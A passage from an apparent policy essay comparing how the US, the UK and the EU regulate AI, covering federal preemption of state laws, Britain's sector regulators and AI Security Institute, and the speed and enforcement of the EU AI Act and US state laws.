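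A ban on state laws also lasts three years whether or not Congress keeps its own rules up to date. Carson argues that over two decades states have protected families while Congress stalled, and the record of 2025 and 2026 supports him. But three years is much shorter than the ten the Senate rejected, and an expiry date gives Congress a reason to return to the subject. One compromise is to displace a state law only where a federal rule on the same point is already in force. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI suggested a similar test, that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

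### Britain's regulators

The UK has no single AI law, so it has avoided a dispute over one. In a March 2023 white paper, the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles within their own sectors: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. The principles gave regulators no new powers, and the government put off legally requiring regulators to consider them.

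Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023) assessed this plan in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*. Two of them, Morley and Floridi, had also proposed Ethics as a Service and again favoured fitting requirements to the context. The group saw advantages in the British approach. For example, the College of Policing could issue binding guidance on live facial recognition for police in England and Wales without waiting for a new act of Parliament. They added that such guidance protects people only as well as the underlying law does.

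In 2015 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. Sandboxes have since spread around the world, and the EU included them in its AI Act. The evidence that they work is weaker than their popularity suggests, since much of it is positive feedback from participating companies. Still, other governments could at least watch the British sandbox operate before they copied it.

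Roberts and colleagues also found that regulators were short of AI expertise and that companies could pay specialists more. Some regulators were much slower than others to address AI. The Information Commissioner's Office, which handles data protection, published a guide to auditing AI, while the equality regulator, which handles discrimination, issued no guidance on AI between 2018 and 2021. Both might have had a role if a hiring tool in London had turned down a disabled applicant during that period.

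General-purpose models are the hardest for this arrangement to govern, because the same model may summarise medical notes, screen tenants and write advertisements. Each regulator sees only the use in its own sector, and none is clearly responsible for a fault in the model itself. If regulators interpret the principles differently, companies may look for the most lenient regulator.

The paper also predicted trouble between the UK government and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The three smaller nations largely control health and education, while the UK Parliament controls data protection, so an AI system in a Scottish hospital falls under both. Scotland published its own AI strategy six months before the UK did, with more emphasis on ethics and less on growth, and the UK government had recently used its veto for the first time to block a Scottish law on another subject.

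Some of the authors' fears have not come true. They warned that a data protection bill would make the Information Commissioner seek government approval for codes of practice. That bill lapsed before the 2024 election, and Parliament's 2025 data law left the requirement out. They also doubted that ministers would give the Digital Markets Unit, set up to restrain the largest technology companies, the legal powers it needed. Parliament granted those powers in 2024.

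The UK government has partly filled the gap on general-purpose models. In November 2023 it founded the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, whose specialists test the most capable models. This gives the sector regulators a shared source of expertise, which Roberts and colleagues had called for. But the government set it up as a research body that depends on developers' cooperation and has no power to stop a release. The EU has gone further in this respect, because it can fine a developer that refuses the AI Office access.

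### Speed, revision and enforcement

The scope of a law may affect its speed more than the level of government that passes it. Central laws have a reputation for being slow, and the EU's high-risk rules will apply to recruitment 40 months after the AI Act entered into force, while California's SB 53 took about three months from signature to application. But Colorado is a single state and, like the EU, had to postpone its law. Colorado and the EU both tried to regulate many kinds of important decision at once, whereas California asked a few large companies to publish documents and report accidents.

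Central law has also been easier to change than some people expected. The EU amended its AI Act less than two years after it entered into force, and less than eight months after the Commission proposed the changes. Roberts and colleagues had thought that the EU could revise its AI rules only until they became law. The quick amendment let the EU ban a new kind of abuse, but it also gave governments that had missed one deadline a later one, and those that are still behind may reasonably hope for another extension. When a US state such as Colorado delays its own law, the delay doesn't affect people in the other 49 states.

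None of the three systems has made enforcement easy. European states were late in naming their authorities, British regulators have unequal expertise, and a small American state may not have the staff to examine a model from one of the world's richest companies. The EU is best placed to measure the problem, because its national authorities must report to the Commission every year. The Commission could publish how many specialists each authority employs, how many complaints it received and systems it examined, and how long each case took. In data protection, other countries established how much enforcement depended on one office in Dublin only after years of disputes. Figures like these could let them spot the next bottleneck after a year.
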